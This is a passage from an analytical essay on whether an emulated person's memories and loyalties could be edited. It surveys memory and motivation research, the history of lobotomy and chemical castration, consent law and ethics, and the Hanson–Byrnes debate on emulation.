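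Merel Kindt's group in Amsterdam tested a milder drug on healthy volunteers. In *Beyond extinction* (2009), Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet taught people to expect an electric shock with a certain picture. The next day, they gave them propranolol, a common heart drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, before a single reminder. A day later, the picture no longer made people startle more strongly, but they still knew that it went with the shock. Even at its most successful, the drug left the factual memory intact. Applied to Ana, it might calm her anger about a broken promise, but she would still remember the promise.

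The finding has been hard to reproduce, even for researchers involved in the original work. Bos, Beckers and Kindt reported in *Noradrenergic blockade of memory reconsolidation* (2014) that the same drug failed to reduce fear, and Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt reported another failure in *In search for boundary conditions of reconsolidation* (2017). Supporters of the theory answer that a memory becomes unstable only under certain conditions. If the reminder is too short, nothing happens, and if it is too long, the person starts to learn something new. That may be true, but nobody can directly observe whether a human memory has become unstable, so it is easy to blame the reminder whenever a study fails.

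Trials with patients are no more consistent. Brunet and colleagues (2018) gave 60 people with post-traumatic stress disorder either propranolol or a placebo before weekly sessions in which they went over an account of their trauma. Those on propranolol improved more. Roullet and colleagues (2021) ran a similar trial with 66 people, and both groups improved by about the same amount. Most of the improvement may have come from going over the memory with a therapist.

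The boldest claim of selective erasure in humans involves electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors induce a brief seizure under anaesthetic to treat severe depression. Kroes and colleagues (2014) showed patients two upsetting picture stories, and a week later reminded them of one story just before a treatment. The next day, patients remembered that story much less well than the other. Patients tested soon after the treatment showed no such loss, which fits the theory that a recalled memory must be stored again, because a failure to store it should take time to appear. However, the groups were small, and Squire, Slater and Chace (1976) had found no amnesia after reminders in patients having the same therapy. One positive study is not enough to conclude that doctors can delete a chosen human memory.

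### Drives that researchers and doctors can change

Motives have proved easier to influence than memories, at least when the motive is a basic one. The hypothalamus helps control hunger, sex, fear and aggression. In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) made cells in a small part of it sensitive to light. Turning on the light made male mice attack targets they would normally leave alone, including females, castrated males and an inflated glove. Silencing the same region made ordinary fights less common. Many cells that were active during fights became less active during mating, so the two drives seem to compete within this small region.

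The mice attacked whatever was there, even a glove; they had not become hostile to anything in particular. Someone with access to the equivalent cells in an emulated guard could presumably make him violent, but he might not distinguish between targets, so they would also have to control whom he met.

Doctors have changed human motives with drugs for Parkinson's disease. The disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward, and dopamine agonists imitate its effects. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, often with no history of doing so. Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, examined 3,090 patients and found at least one such disorder in 17.1% of those on an agonist and 6.9% of the others. The study examined patients at only one point in time and did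 not assign treatments at random, so it can't prove that the drugs caused the whole difference. But the disorders often fade when doctors reduce the dose, which is strong evidence that the drugs help cause them.

A controller could learn two things from these patients. A general chemical change can produce strong and specific new wants in a person who otherwise seems much the same. But the chemical does not choose the object. The same class of drug leads one patient to slot machines and another to online shopping, presumably because of differences in their brains, histories and opportunities, and most patients develop neither problem. (Cruder interventions, such as lobotomy and chemical castration, also reduce drives without much control over what else changes.)

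### Does deep brain stimulation change personality?

Deep brain stimulation can target parts of the brain more precisely than a drug can. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and a device under the skin of the chest sends continuous pulses through them. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease, and sometimes for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Because they can adjust the stimulation and its effects are largely reversible, it is the closest medicine has come to being able to turn a person's motives up or down.

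In 2004 a Dutch team led by Albert Leentjens described a man with Parkinson's disease who became manic with his brain stimulator on and could hardly move with it off. Doctors could find no setting that avoided both. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients with stimulators in Paris, and many said they no longer felt like themselves, even though their movement had improved. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) described a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's songs after months of stimulation. He went back to his old favourites whenever the battery ran low.

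In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued that ethicists had relied far too heavily on such reports. They traced the claims and found few first-hand studies and a small number of repeatedly cited cases. The reported changes often have other possible explanations. Parkinson's disease itself alters mood and motivation. Doctors usually reduce patients' dopamine drugs after the operation, which can cause apathy. A person who has organised his life around an illness may also feel strange once the symptoms ease.

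Part of the dispute is about the word "personality". Gilbert and his co-authors are right that there is little evidence that stimulation commonly causes a lasting change in overall character. But a controller does not need to change someone's overall character. Mania, apathy and a new taste in music are changes in motivation whatever we call them, and doctors have seen some of them come and go with the current. But doctors have not shown that they can choose the change beforehand, and the man who began to like Johnny Cash did so as an unintended effect of stimulation.

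### Attachment and oxytocin

If a single chemical could create trust, loyalty might be easy to instill. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and nursing, was the obvious candidate. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues asked men to play a game in which an investor can give money to a stranger. The money grows before it reaches the stranger, who may return some of it or keep it all. After a nasal spray of oxytocin, 13 of 29 investors gave the maximum, compared with 6 of 29 after a placebo.

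These groups were small, and a larger test did not reproduce the result. *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020), which recruited 677 men and fixed its methods and analysis in advance, found no overall effect of oxytocin on trust. Ernst Fehr co-authored both this study and the original. A further analysis suggested a possible effect among men who were not very trusting to begin with, but that would need its own replication.

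Attachment in prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, does not seem to depend on a single mechanism. The animal evidence for oxytocin once looked much stronger, because drugs that block oxytocin receptors had stopped the voles from forming these pairs. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) then used gene editing to breed voles with no working oxytocin receptor. *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* reports that these animals still preferred their partners to strangers and raised young. Perhaps other chemicals take over when an animal develops without the receptor, or perhaps the older drugs also acted on something else. Oxytocin may still matter, since Annaliese Beery's group at Berkeley reported in 2025 that voles without the receptor were slower to form friendships and less selective about them.

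An older experiment is more encouraging for an editor. Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004) used a virus to add receptors for vasopressin, a related hormone, to the reward system of male meadow voles, which do not normally pair off. The treated males came to prefer a female they had lived with. The treatment made them readier to bond, but which female each male bonded with still depended on whom he had shared a cage with.

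### What the researchers wrote, and what was already there

Researchers can strengthen or weaken drives and simple associations, or link them to something new. No one has implanted a chosen belief, or a loyalty to a particular person, in any brain. In the memory experiments, the light used to control neurons supplied little of the memories' content.

| Experiment | What the researchers chose | What the animal's brain supplied |
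|---|---|---|
| Ramirez and colleagues | Which place went with a shock | The pattern of cells for that place |
| Redondo and colleagues | Whether a memory went with shocks or with females | The memory, and the circuits for approach and avoidance |
| Nabavi and colleagues | How strongly a pathway drove the amygdala | The rest of an association learned earlier |
| Vetere and colleagues | Which smell cells fired together with which good or bad signal | Inborn wiring for the smell and for good and bad |
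| Julian and colleagues | Which context's cells fired | The rule that the mouse had learned there |

The researchers made cells fire at the same time and relied on the brain's own learning to form the new connections, so they did not set those directly either. In that sense, these experiments are closer to staging an artificial experience than to rewriting a file. The method works without anyone knowing which synapses have to change, but it can only join things that the brain already represents.

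Suppose the company tried the shortcut on Ana. It could find the cells that become active when she thinks of the director and activate them whenever something delights her. Judging by the mouse experiments, she might come to like him. But liking is only one part of loyalty. A loyal person can also work out what would serve somebody's interests in a situation new to both of them, and no animal experiment has come close to producing that kind of judgement.

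Beliefs are similarly hard to edit. A mouse's fear of box A links a place to an outcome, but Ana's belief that nobody promised to release her after a year has to fit with her memories of negotiating the contract, her plans for afterwards and her habit of counting the weeks. If only her memory of the promise were removed, the rest would still suggest that it was made.

### What would be easier in an emulation

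A controller would need no virus, fibre or surgery to reach an emulated person's cells. It would not have to tag cells in advance, because the computer could record which were active at any moment. Memories from before the scan would take an extra step. The company could start a branch of Ana, ask her about the promise, and record which cells became active as she answered. It could then use that record on another branch that had never heard the question. The record would show which cells take part in recalling the promise, but not which of their connections store it.

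Edits to an emulation would be more precise too. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, warns that light also changes the behaviour of untagged neurons in the same region, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to the engram alone. In an emulation, a controller could change one synapse and leave its neighbours unchanged. The controller could also reproduce the timing of signals, and so might succeed where Ramirez and colleagues failed in CA1. Both abilities depend on how accurate the emulation is.

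The largest gain from emulation may be repeatability. Experimenters have to compare groups of mice, and no two mice have the same brain or receive quite the same injection. Redondo and colleagues excluded 22 of 319 mice because too few cells in the target region had taken up the tag. They also had to kill the mice and slice their brains to see which cells had been active. With an emulation, the controller could edit one copy, leave another alone and put both through the same day, so that any difference beyond random noise would come from the edit. The controller could repeat this thousands of times, and could ask the subject what she remembered instead of inferring a memory from whether she stood still.

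Even with all of this, the controller wouldn't know what to write, because nobody has a map for "the director deserves my help" like the one researchers had for the smell of acetophenone. The cells involved would also belong to other memories. If the CA1 cells active for two boxes overlap by 30%, the cells active for two of Ana's colleagues may well overlap considerably, and an edit aimed at one colleague could change how she feels about the other.

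## What happened when states and doctors altered people's desires?

Doctors altered human motives on a large scale long before anyone could tag a memory in a mouse. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons cut into the brains of tens of thousands of psychiatric patients. Courts and prisons have since ordered or offered drugs that suppress sexual desire. The doctors often had only a rough idea of how their methods worked, and many of the people they treated were in custody. These cases are therefore the closest historical parallel to a controller editing an emulation.

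### Lobotomy

The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz believed that in illnesses such as severe paranoia, persistent patterns of thought crowd out normal ones. According to *The Legacy of Egas Moniz*, he hoped to break these patterns by cutting the fibres between the frontal lobes and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. He and the neurosurgeon Almeida Lima first destroyed the fibres with injections of alcohol. They then switched to a leucotome, a narrow rod with a cutting loop, and cut six cores of tissue on each side.

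Moniz published his first 20 cases in 1936. He reported complete remission in 35% of the patients, mild improvement in another 35% and no change in the rest, according to *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025). His figures are hard to trust. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* points to possible reporting bias and poor measurement, and notes that in 1937 Moniz called the operation "always safe" without mentioning any adverse events. He won a Nobel Prize for the operation in 1949.

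In the United States, the neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts made larger cuts and called the operation a lobotomy. They pushed a blunt instrument blindly into the frontal lobes and swept it through the tissue. Six days after the operation, their first patient, Alice Hammatt, was agitated, disoriented and had trouble with language, but Freeman and Watts still considered the operation a success. Freeman later switched to a quicker method, hammering a tool resembling an ice pick through the thin bone above the eye. It required no surgeon or operating theatre, so even a poor and crowded hospital could afford it. In 1952, he operated on 228 patients in West Virginia in about two weeks.

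Estimates of the number of lobotomies in the United States usually run from 40,000 to 50,000. In England and Wales, surgeons operated on more than 10,000 patients between 1942 and 1954. Tooth and Newton's government survey of those patients, published in 1961, classed 41% as recovered or greatly improved, while 4% had died. *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon, questions the success rate because the survey could not assess long-term effects. The survey also had no comparison group. A 1964 study by McKenzie and Kaczanowski compared Canadian patients who had the operation with similar patients who had not, and found little difference in how many had left hospital after five years.

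Many patients did become calmer, but they often lost other abilities. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network*, a 2026 review, lists loss of will, indifference, loss of social control, and trouble with planning among the effects. One doctor of the period, quoted in the Devon history, thought every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality". Hospitals tended to count quieter patients as improved, so their records could show a loss of initiative as a success.

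### Who was chosen, and who agreed?

According to *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, doctors used lobotomy indiscriminately, partly because they had few other treatments and partly to relieve overcrowded asylums. The stated criteria reserved it for desperate cases. Hare (1952), in *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy*, says his Bristol hospitals followed the usual British criteria, which were that other treatments had failed, that the patient had almost no chance of recovering unaided, and usually that the patient was still emotionally tense or interested in other people. Freeman and Watts also advised restricting the operation to severe illness.

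Women made up nearly 60% of the lobotomy patients in a 1951 survey of American hospitals. Hospitals commonly relied on a relative's permission, and sometimes that relative was the one who wanted the patient to change. In 1941, Joseph Kennedy arranged a lobotomy for his 23-year-old daughter Rosemary, who had become defiant and prone to outbursts. The operation left her unable to live independently. In 1960, Walter Freeman lobotomized Howard Dully, a twelve-year-old whose stepmother found him impossible. Freeman's notes on the boy's behaviour included daydreaming and objecting to going to bed.

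Lobotomy declined quickly after 1954, when American hospitals began using chlorpromazine, the first effective antipsychotic drug. Evidence of harm had been building for years, and the Soviet Union had banned the operation in 1950. But the timing suggests that many hospitals stopped mainly because they had found a cheaper way to calm their patients. Freeman continued until 1967, when a patient died after her third lobotomy.

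### Consent in custody: the Kaimowitz case

Surgeons went on to try smaller and more precise operations, and one proposal led to an important judgment on consent. In 1972, two doctors at the Lafayette Clinic in Detroit planned to study 24 men whom Michigan had confined as "criminal sexual psychopaths". The doctors would destroy part of the amygdala in some and give others cyproterone acetate, a drug that counteracts male hormones, to find out which better controlled aggression in men living in institutions.

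The doctors found only one suitable candidate for surgery. The authorities had charged "John Doe", as the court called him, with murdering and raping a student nurse, and he had spent 17 years in a state hospital without a criminal trial. He signed a detailed consent form, and two review committees approved the plan. A lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, heard about the plan, told a newspaper and sued. The state withdrew the money and the doctors dropped the study, but the judges ruled anyway because someone might revive it.

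In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the Wayne County Circuit Court held that people the state detains in mental hospitals cannot give valid consent to experimental brain surgery intended to change their behaviour. Consent has to be competent, knowing and voluntary, and the judges thought all three were in doubt.

The judges accepted that Doe was intelligent enough to understand the proposal. But staff had made nearly every decision for him for years, which left him badly prepared to make this one, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted. Nobody understood the amygdala well enough to tell him what surgery there would do, and it could cause rage as well as calm. The judges also didn't think he could choose freely when his release might depend on pleasing the staff, who also decided whether he could have a lamp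 in his room or go on a picnic with his family. Doe had agreed partly to show that he was a cooperative patient.

In January 1973, a review committee member asked a detained man who was waiting for surgeons to implant electrodes in his brain whether he would want the operation if he were free. He said yes, if tests showed that it would help. A court later ruled his detention unconstitutional and released him, and he withdrew his consent. Publicity and new legal advice may also have helped change his mind. Even so, his earlier answer was a poor guide to what he would want once he was free.

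The judges also relied on the US Constitution. They reasoned that the right to express ideas would be worthless without a right to form them, and that surgery that dulls emotion and memory interferes with forming ideas. They added that no privacy deserves more protection than the privacy of one's own mind.

The judges' argument about knowledge seems too broad. If uncertainty about an operation rules out informed consent, a free patient could not agree to experimental surgery either. The ruling also prevented detained patients from having the operation even if they really wanted it. The judges still allowed detained patients to consent to accepted brain surgery, and they left open whether patients could consent to this operation if it became accepted. Because the ruling came from a trial court, it did not bind courts elsewhere. California relied more on procedure. According to the California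 Court of Appeal's *Aden v. Younger*, its law gave patients a right to refuse psychosurgery and required those who wanted it to give written consent, which they could withdraw at any time.

### How testosterone-lowering drugs work

The drug in the Detroit study belongs to a group that doctors have used on sex offenders for decades, a practice known as chemical castration. The brain normally prompts the pituitary gland to release hormones that make the testes produce testosterone. Medroxyprogesterone acetate, which is also a contraceptive, reduces those hormones. Cyproterone acetate does the same and also stops testosterone from acting on cells. GnRH agonists overstimulate the pituitary until it stops responding, which can lower testosterone to the level found before puberty.

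Men on these drugs usually have fewer sexual thoughts, less desire and more difficulty getting an erection. The effects mostly wear off after treatment stops. Side effects include weight gain, hot flushes, breast growth and weaker bones.

Lowering testosterone weakens sexual desire in general but does not redirect it. In a trial published in 2020, Landgren and colleagues gave 52 men with paedophilic disorder who had sought help an injection of either a placebo or degarelix, a drug that lowers testosterone within days. Neither the men nor the staff who assessed them knew who had received which. Two weeks later, scores for the risk of committing abuse had fallen more in the degarelix group. These men were less preoccupied with sex and had fewer symptoms of paedophilic disorder, but they did no better than the placebo group on empathy or self-control. Two men in the degarelix group went into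 hospital with suicidal thoughts.

### From Turing to Louisiana

In 1952, an English court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for a relationship with another man. As a condition of probation, he accepted a year of treatment with synthetic oestrogen, which suppresses testosterone. The alternative was probably prison. He became impotent and his breasts grew, but there is no sign that the treatment changed which sex he was attracted to. He died of cyanide poisoning in 1954, about a year after the treatment ended, and an inquest ruled his death a suicide. Some people have blamed the hormones for his death, but the evidence is inconclusive.

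California passed the first American chemical castration law in 1996. It allows judges to require medroxyprogesterone as a condition of parole after a first serious sexual offence against a child under 13, and obliges them to do so after a second. Offenders can choose surgical castration instead. Other countries followed, including Poland in 2009, South Korea in 2010 and Indonesia in 2016. Indonesia's medical association said its members would not carry out the punishment. In 2015, South Korea's Constitutional Court accepted compulsory treatment in principle but objected that offenders had no way to show, after years in prison, that they no longer needed it.

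Louisiana has allowed chemical castration since 2008, and in 2024 it became the first state to let judges impose surgical castration. ABC News reported in *Louisiana becomes first state to allow surgical castration as punishment* that 2,224 people were then in the state's prisons for the relevant crimes, but the law covers only offences committed from August 2024. According to *The Cutting Edge*, a law review article, a court-appointed medical expert must first find the offender "an appropriate candidate" and has 60 days to decide.

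A judge first used the law in September 2026, to sentence Carrol Ray Clark, who had pleaded guilty to second-degree rape and other offences. News From The States' *A Louisiana sex offender's surgical castration sentence might never happen* (2026) calls him probably the first American sentenced to surgical castration without his consent, but also reports that he agreed to it in a plea bargain, along with 35 years in prison. If he later refuses the operation, he faces another three to five years. The law requires the operation to take place at least a week before his release, when he will be at least 86. The state representative who promoted the law expects that the operation "will likely never happen". Louisiana's prison service employs nobody to perform the surgery and has no record of carrying out chemical castration.

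### The voluntary programme in England and Wales

England and Wales have a more developed, voluntary programme. It began as a pilot at Whatton prison in 2007, according to the BBC's *Chemical castration for sex offenders to be trialled in 20 prisons*. The newspaper phrase "chemical castration" is misleading, because prisoners usually start with an SSRI, a type of antidepressant that can reduce intrusive sexual thoughts. Some later ask for a drug that acts on testosterone.

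*Medical Management of Problematic Sexual Arousal for People With a Sexual Conviction* (Winder, Grubin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed sixteen years of the programme. According to NTU's summary of the review, *Challenges and progress in the medical management of problematic sexual arousal* (2026), sexual compulsivity scores fell by about 30% among men who began taking the medication, and about 38% of participants had a clinically significant reduction. Many men also said they could concentrate better, which may help them in therapy, and some described a new sense of who they were. The compulsivity scores are based on the men's own answers about their thoughts and behaviour, and prisoners have obvious reasons to report progress.

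The UK government plans to extend the programme from four prisons to twenty. Around 6,400 offenders would be offered treatment, according to Scottish Legal News' *UK government to expand chemical castration trial for sex offenders*. *Sexual Offences* (Richards, 2025), a written answer to Parliament, confirmed in November 2025 that the Ministry of Justice was still exploring whether it could make treatment mandatory. The ministry had not ruled this out by July 2026, according to Madsen's report from Denmark, *Pædofile kastreres* (2026).

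Winder and colleagues oppose forcing men to take the drugs. They think compulsion would damage trust between patients and clinicians and discourage men from engaging with treatment, which might make reoffending more likely. Staff would also have trouble checking that everyone took the drugs and deciding when treatment should end.

### Does it reduce reoffending?

The most dramatic figures come from surgical castration. In 1989, Wille and Beier compared 99 castrated sex offenders in West Germany with 35 who had applied for the operation but not had it. Over an average of about eleven years, 3% of the castrated men committed another sexual offence, against 46% of the others. However, many in the comparison group had withdrawn their applications. The men who went through with the operation may have been more determined to avoid reoffending, so surgery may not account for the whole difference.

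A study of medication in Oregon has the same weakness. Maletzky, Tolan and McFarland reported in 2006 on men whom doctors had assessed before their release from prison. The doctors thought some of the men needed medroxyprogesterone, and 79 of these received it while 55 did not. None of the treated men committed a new sexual offence during the follow-up. Almost a third of the untreated men committed some new offence, and more than half of those offences were sexual. The comparison is better than most, because doctors had recommended the drug for both groups. But some reasons for missing treatment, such as refusing it or avoiding supervision, could predict reoffending.

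Random assignment would deal with this problem, but few researchers have managed it. A 2015 Cochrane review by Khan and colleagues found seven randomised trials of drugs for sexual offending, with 138 participants in total. The trials were all more than twenty years old, and only two formally reported reoffending. In one of these, all five men assigned to medroxyprogesterone without therapy dropped out immediately, even though a court had ordered their treatment. Landgren's trial is much better designed, but it measured risk for only weeks and did not track crimes over the following years. Researchers in England are setting up a randomised trial of fluoxetine, an SSRI.

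Testosterone-lowering drugs probably prevent some offences by men who want help and whose offending is driven by strong sexual desire, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. There is even less reason to expect the same benefit from forcing the drugs on men who don't want them, and no reason to expect much benefit where the motive is anger or a wish for control.

### Could a state impose such treatment?

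Even if the drugs worked well and had few side effects, many people would say that a court may imprison an offender without his consent but may not medicate him without it. The philosopher Thomas Douglas questioned this in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention* (2014). Prison takes away important rights to freedom of movement and association. Most people accept this because they think someone who commits a serious crime loses part of his claim to those rights. Douglas asks why the offender would then keep his full claim to bodily integrity, the right not to have others interfere with his body. An injection may interfere with someone's life less than ten years in a cell would. Douglas concludes that the usual appeal to bodily integrity fails to show why states need consent for such treatment, but not that they should impose it.

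One answer is that bodily integrity is a stronger right than freedom of movement. Elizabeth Shaw defended the right to bodily integrity against Douglas's argument in a reply in *Neuroethics*. The answer is plausible for surgery, which is often permanent and carries a risk of death. It is less convincing for a mild drug with reversible effects, especially since many prisoners would prefer the drug to a longer sentence.

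Jared Craig appealed instead to mental integrity, a claimed right not to have one's mind altered without consent. Prison confines a person but leaves him to form his own response to it, whereas a drug that acts on the brain changes the desires that shape his response. Douglas's defenders can reply that prison changes minds too. The judges in Michigan said that John Doe's 17 years in hospital had affected his ability to make decisions. But those changes came through his experiences, and he could still resent what was happening and argue against it.

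A man whose testosterone has been lowered by court order can do that too, because he keeps his beliefs, his loyalties and his opinion of the judge. Craig's objection would therefore apply much more strongly to an edit that made a prisoner approve of his imprisonment. Douglas's comparison with prison also depends on the person having committed a crime. Ana, the emulated translator, has done nothing to make her liable to either punishment, so his argument doesn't justify her company editing her.

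States more often offer treatment than impose it, usually in return for an earlier release. Critics say a prisoner's consent under these conditions is not valid. Douglas and four colleagues replied in *Coercion, Incarceration, and Chemical Castration* (2013) that the offer may be justified even if the consent is invalid, because it can increase the offender's autonomy. It gives him another option now, and later he may be out of prison and free of urges that interfere with his other plans. Their argument depends on how bad the alternative is and who made it so. If a state had lengthened a sentence to make the drug attractive, the extra option would hardly increase the prisoner's freedom.

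Doctors also have an interest in the dispute, since they would have to carry out the treatment. The American Medical Association accepts court-ordered procedures only when they are effective as therapy and not a punishment or "solely a mechanism of social control".

### Suppressing a motive and installing one

Doctors found that lobotomy and chemical castration changed behaviour, and used them widely before they knew much about the effects. They had no theory of how the brain produces motives. A controller might do the same with emulations, and would have fewer reasons to wait. The Lafayette Clinic needed a consent form, approval from two committees and money from the state, and a newspaper report and a lawsuit still stopped it. A company that edits a copy of Ana on its own computers might not need anyone's permission.

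But neither treatment gave anyone a new aim. Lobotomy could make a rebellious patient quiet without making him care about the hospital's goals, and it often left him less able to pursue any goal. That would not suit a company that wants Ana to translate well. Testosterone-lowering drugs are more selective because the sex drive depends largely on a single hormone. No known hormone has as much influence on the wish to leave a job or on Ana's trust in her sister.

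## Could desires be rewritten by trial and error, or only by understanding the brain?

A controller that followed the lobotomists' example would use black-box search, making many different changes to copies of an emulated person and keeping whichever produced the behaviour it wanted. The alternative is mechanistic understanding, which means knowing which parts of a brain produce a motive, and how, well enough to predict what a change will do. How much of this a controller would know depends partly on how people manage to build emulations, and Robin Hanson and Steven Byrnes disagree about that.

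### Hanson: a mind that runs but cannot be read

Hanson, like Sandberg and Bostrom, expects people to run emulations long before they understand them. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, published in Scientific American, he says emulation requires cheap computers, detailed scans and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. He does not require an explanation of how the cells together produce a wish or a plan.

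Hanson argues in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog, that because brains evolved to process signals, evolution must have shielded those signals from most of the other physical activity in the tissue. He concludes that a modeller can leave out most of that activity, as the makers of artificial ears do. The writer Tim Lee objected that nobody built the brain to a specification, so modellers would have to guess which details matter, and their small errors would grow as they do in long-range weather forecasts. Hanson answered that the weather does not process signals, so nothing has shielded its large patterns from its small ones.

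Even if Hanson is right that a brain can be copied this way, the copy would be hard to alter. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2016) compared the brain with tangled financial software from decades ago, of which only the machine code survives. Someone with dozens of such programs would still struggle to extract a clean, general version. Rafal Smigrodzki thought brains were more orderly, with distinct modules and a few basic principles that organise the rest through learning. He pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass several brain structures and still move a limb. Hanson replied that one example does not show that brains are more modular than ordinary software. The example does suggest that engineers can work around a part when they can measure the result they want, such as the position of an arm, but loyalty is much harder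 to measure.

Hanson writes in his summary of *The Age of Em* that emulations cannot be usefully reorganised "beyond a limited set of tweaks", but the set might not be small, since he also imagines an economy with 1,000 useful tweaks. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* compares making such tweaks to changing the background colour of a web page, which most people can do with enough prodding, even without knowing the language the page is written in.

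### Byrnes: no copy without understanding

Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms for their bearing on AI safety, doubts that anyone could build an emulation in Hanson's way. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he contrasts two kinds of program. The first is an enormous list of numbered neurons, with each one's properties and connections. It might reproduce a particular person perfectly, but nobody could do anything else with it. Byrnes calls it a "binary blob" and says if you change random bits, "it mostly just breaks".

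The other program looks like complicated machine-learning software. Its learning algorithms are readable and its variables have sensible names, such as "value function" or "prediction error vector". Someone with this version could experiment with it. Byrnes imagines giving the cortex ten times as many neurons, or replacing all the normal innate drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price. He would prefer the blob because it would be safer, but he expects only the readable version to be achievable.

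One of his eight examples concerns breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, oxytocin cells in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, and the resulting pulse of hormone releases the milk. Researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to explain and could reach the cells fairly easily, but explaining it took another twenty years after the experiments that defined the problem. They found that the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches through which neurons normally receive signals. An engineer who knows what the cells are for could program a pulse every few minutes, but one who builds up from individual cells has to discover the whole mechanism.

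Taste aversion is another example. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. A 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum found two chemical processes that seem to explain the delay. Both begin in the relevant neurons 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. A laboratory that assumed a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds could not make sense of its data.

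These examples don't show that Hanson's route is impossible. Once someone finds a strange mechanism, modellers can add it to their description of that type of cell, and Hanson allows a century or more for the work. Byrnes's better point is that nobody can tell which detail is missing from a misbehaving emulation without knowing what its parts are supposed to do. His earlier post *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that people trying to emulate a brain would necessarily come to understand it along the way. If so, whoever built the first emulation would already know a good deal about how to edit one.

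But although the learning algorithms are clear in Byrnes's readable program, what a particular person has learned is still a giant, illegible database of numbers. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which changes with experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies goals and rewards. Hunger and the pleasure of company would belong mainly to steering. The trust that Ana, the emulated translator, has in her sister would be somewhere in the database. A controller with Byrnes's program could therefore change what Ana finds rewarding, but would not know how to write loyalty to her director into that database.

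### Complete data about a simple chip

Perhaps enough data would fill the gap, since a controller could record every cell in Ana's emulation for as long as it liked. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much such complete access would reveal about a machine that engineers already understand. The machine was the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written a simulation accurate enough to run the console's games. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

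Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip as neuroscientists study brains, treating three games as its behaviours. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, because they carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the other games did not need. A careless researcher might wrongly conclude that one of these transistors was specifically for playing Donkey Kong.

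Other methods were misleading too. A few transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A search for patterns across all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

A controller could easily make the same mistakes with Ana. If it silenced her neurons one group at a time, it might find that she stopped defending her sister when a particular group was silenced. That group might store her loyalty, but it might instead help her recognise faces or imagine what other people feel.

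Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Brains and chips differ in many ways, and the experiment examined only the first moments of each game. They also suggest that having the chip repeat one simple operation could have made the experiments more informative. A controller could try something similar with an emulation by replaying the same few seconds of thought with one change at a time. Michael Lewicki, a specialist in neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one team's failure with a chip is weak evidence of what a whole field could achieve in decades of work on the brain. That seems right, since the study shows only that these particular methods failed even with complete data.

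Artificial neural networks raised the same difficulty. Researchers know every connection in such a network, its learning rule and every training example. Yet *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) said that they still lacked a meaningful understanding of how these networks work. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) considers the possibility that a trained network has no short explanation. Researchers might then understand the compact principles by which a brain develops and learns, but never find a simple account of everything it has learned. This fits Byrnes's picture of a readable program with an unreadable database inside it.

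*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) defines understanding in a way that would suit a controller well. It represents a brain as a network of nodes, each of which repeatedly calculates a new value from its own value and those of its neighbours. An intervention changes what one node calculates at one moment. Someone has reverse-engineered the network, under this definition, if she can write a short program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that would produce it. The program has to be short so that it cannot succeed by brute force.

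Gurushankar and Grover prove that no general method can do this for every possible network. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it behaves in a given way. However, the theorem would not strictly apply to an emulation, which has finite memory, and a controller needs to edit only one brain. Gurushankar and Grover also solve some small examples, including a toy version of the brain's reward network. Their definition accepts any result within a class. To treat addiction, for instance, any change that stops a drug from being rewarding might be enough. A controller who would accept many forms of obedience has an easier problem than one who wants a particular feeling.

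### How a black-box search works

A controller without this understanding could proceed as follows.

1. Restore Ana from a saved state.
2. Apply a candidate edit.
3. Run the edited copy through a test, such as a day of work that includes an opportunity to betray the director.
4. Score the copy on how loyally she behaved and how well she translated.
5. Keep the edit if the score is high enough, and otherwise discard it.
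6. Return to the saved state and try another edit.

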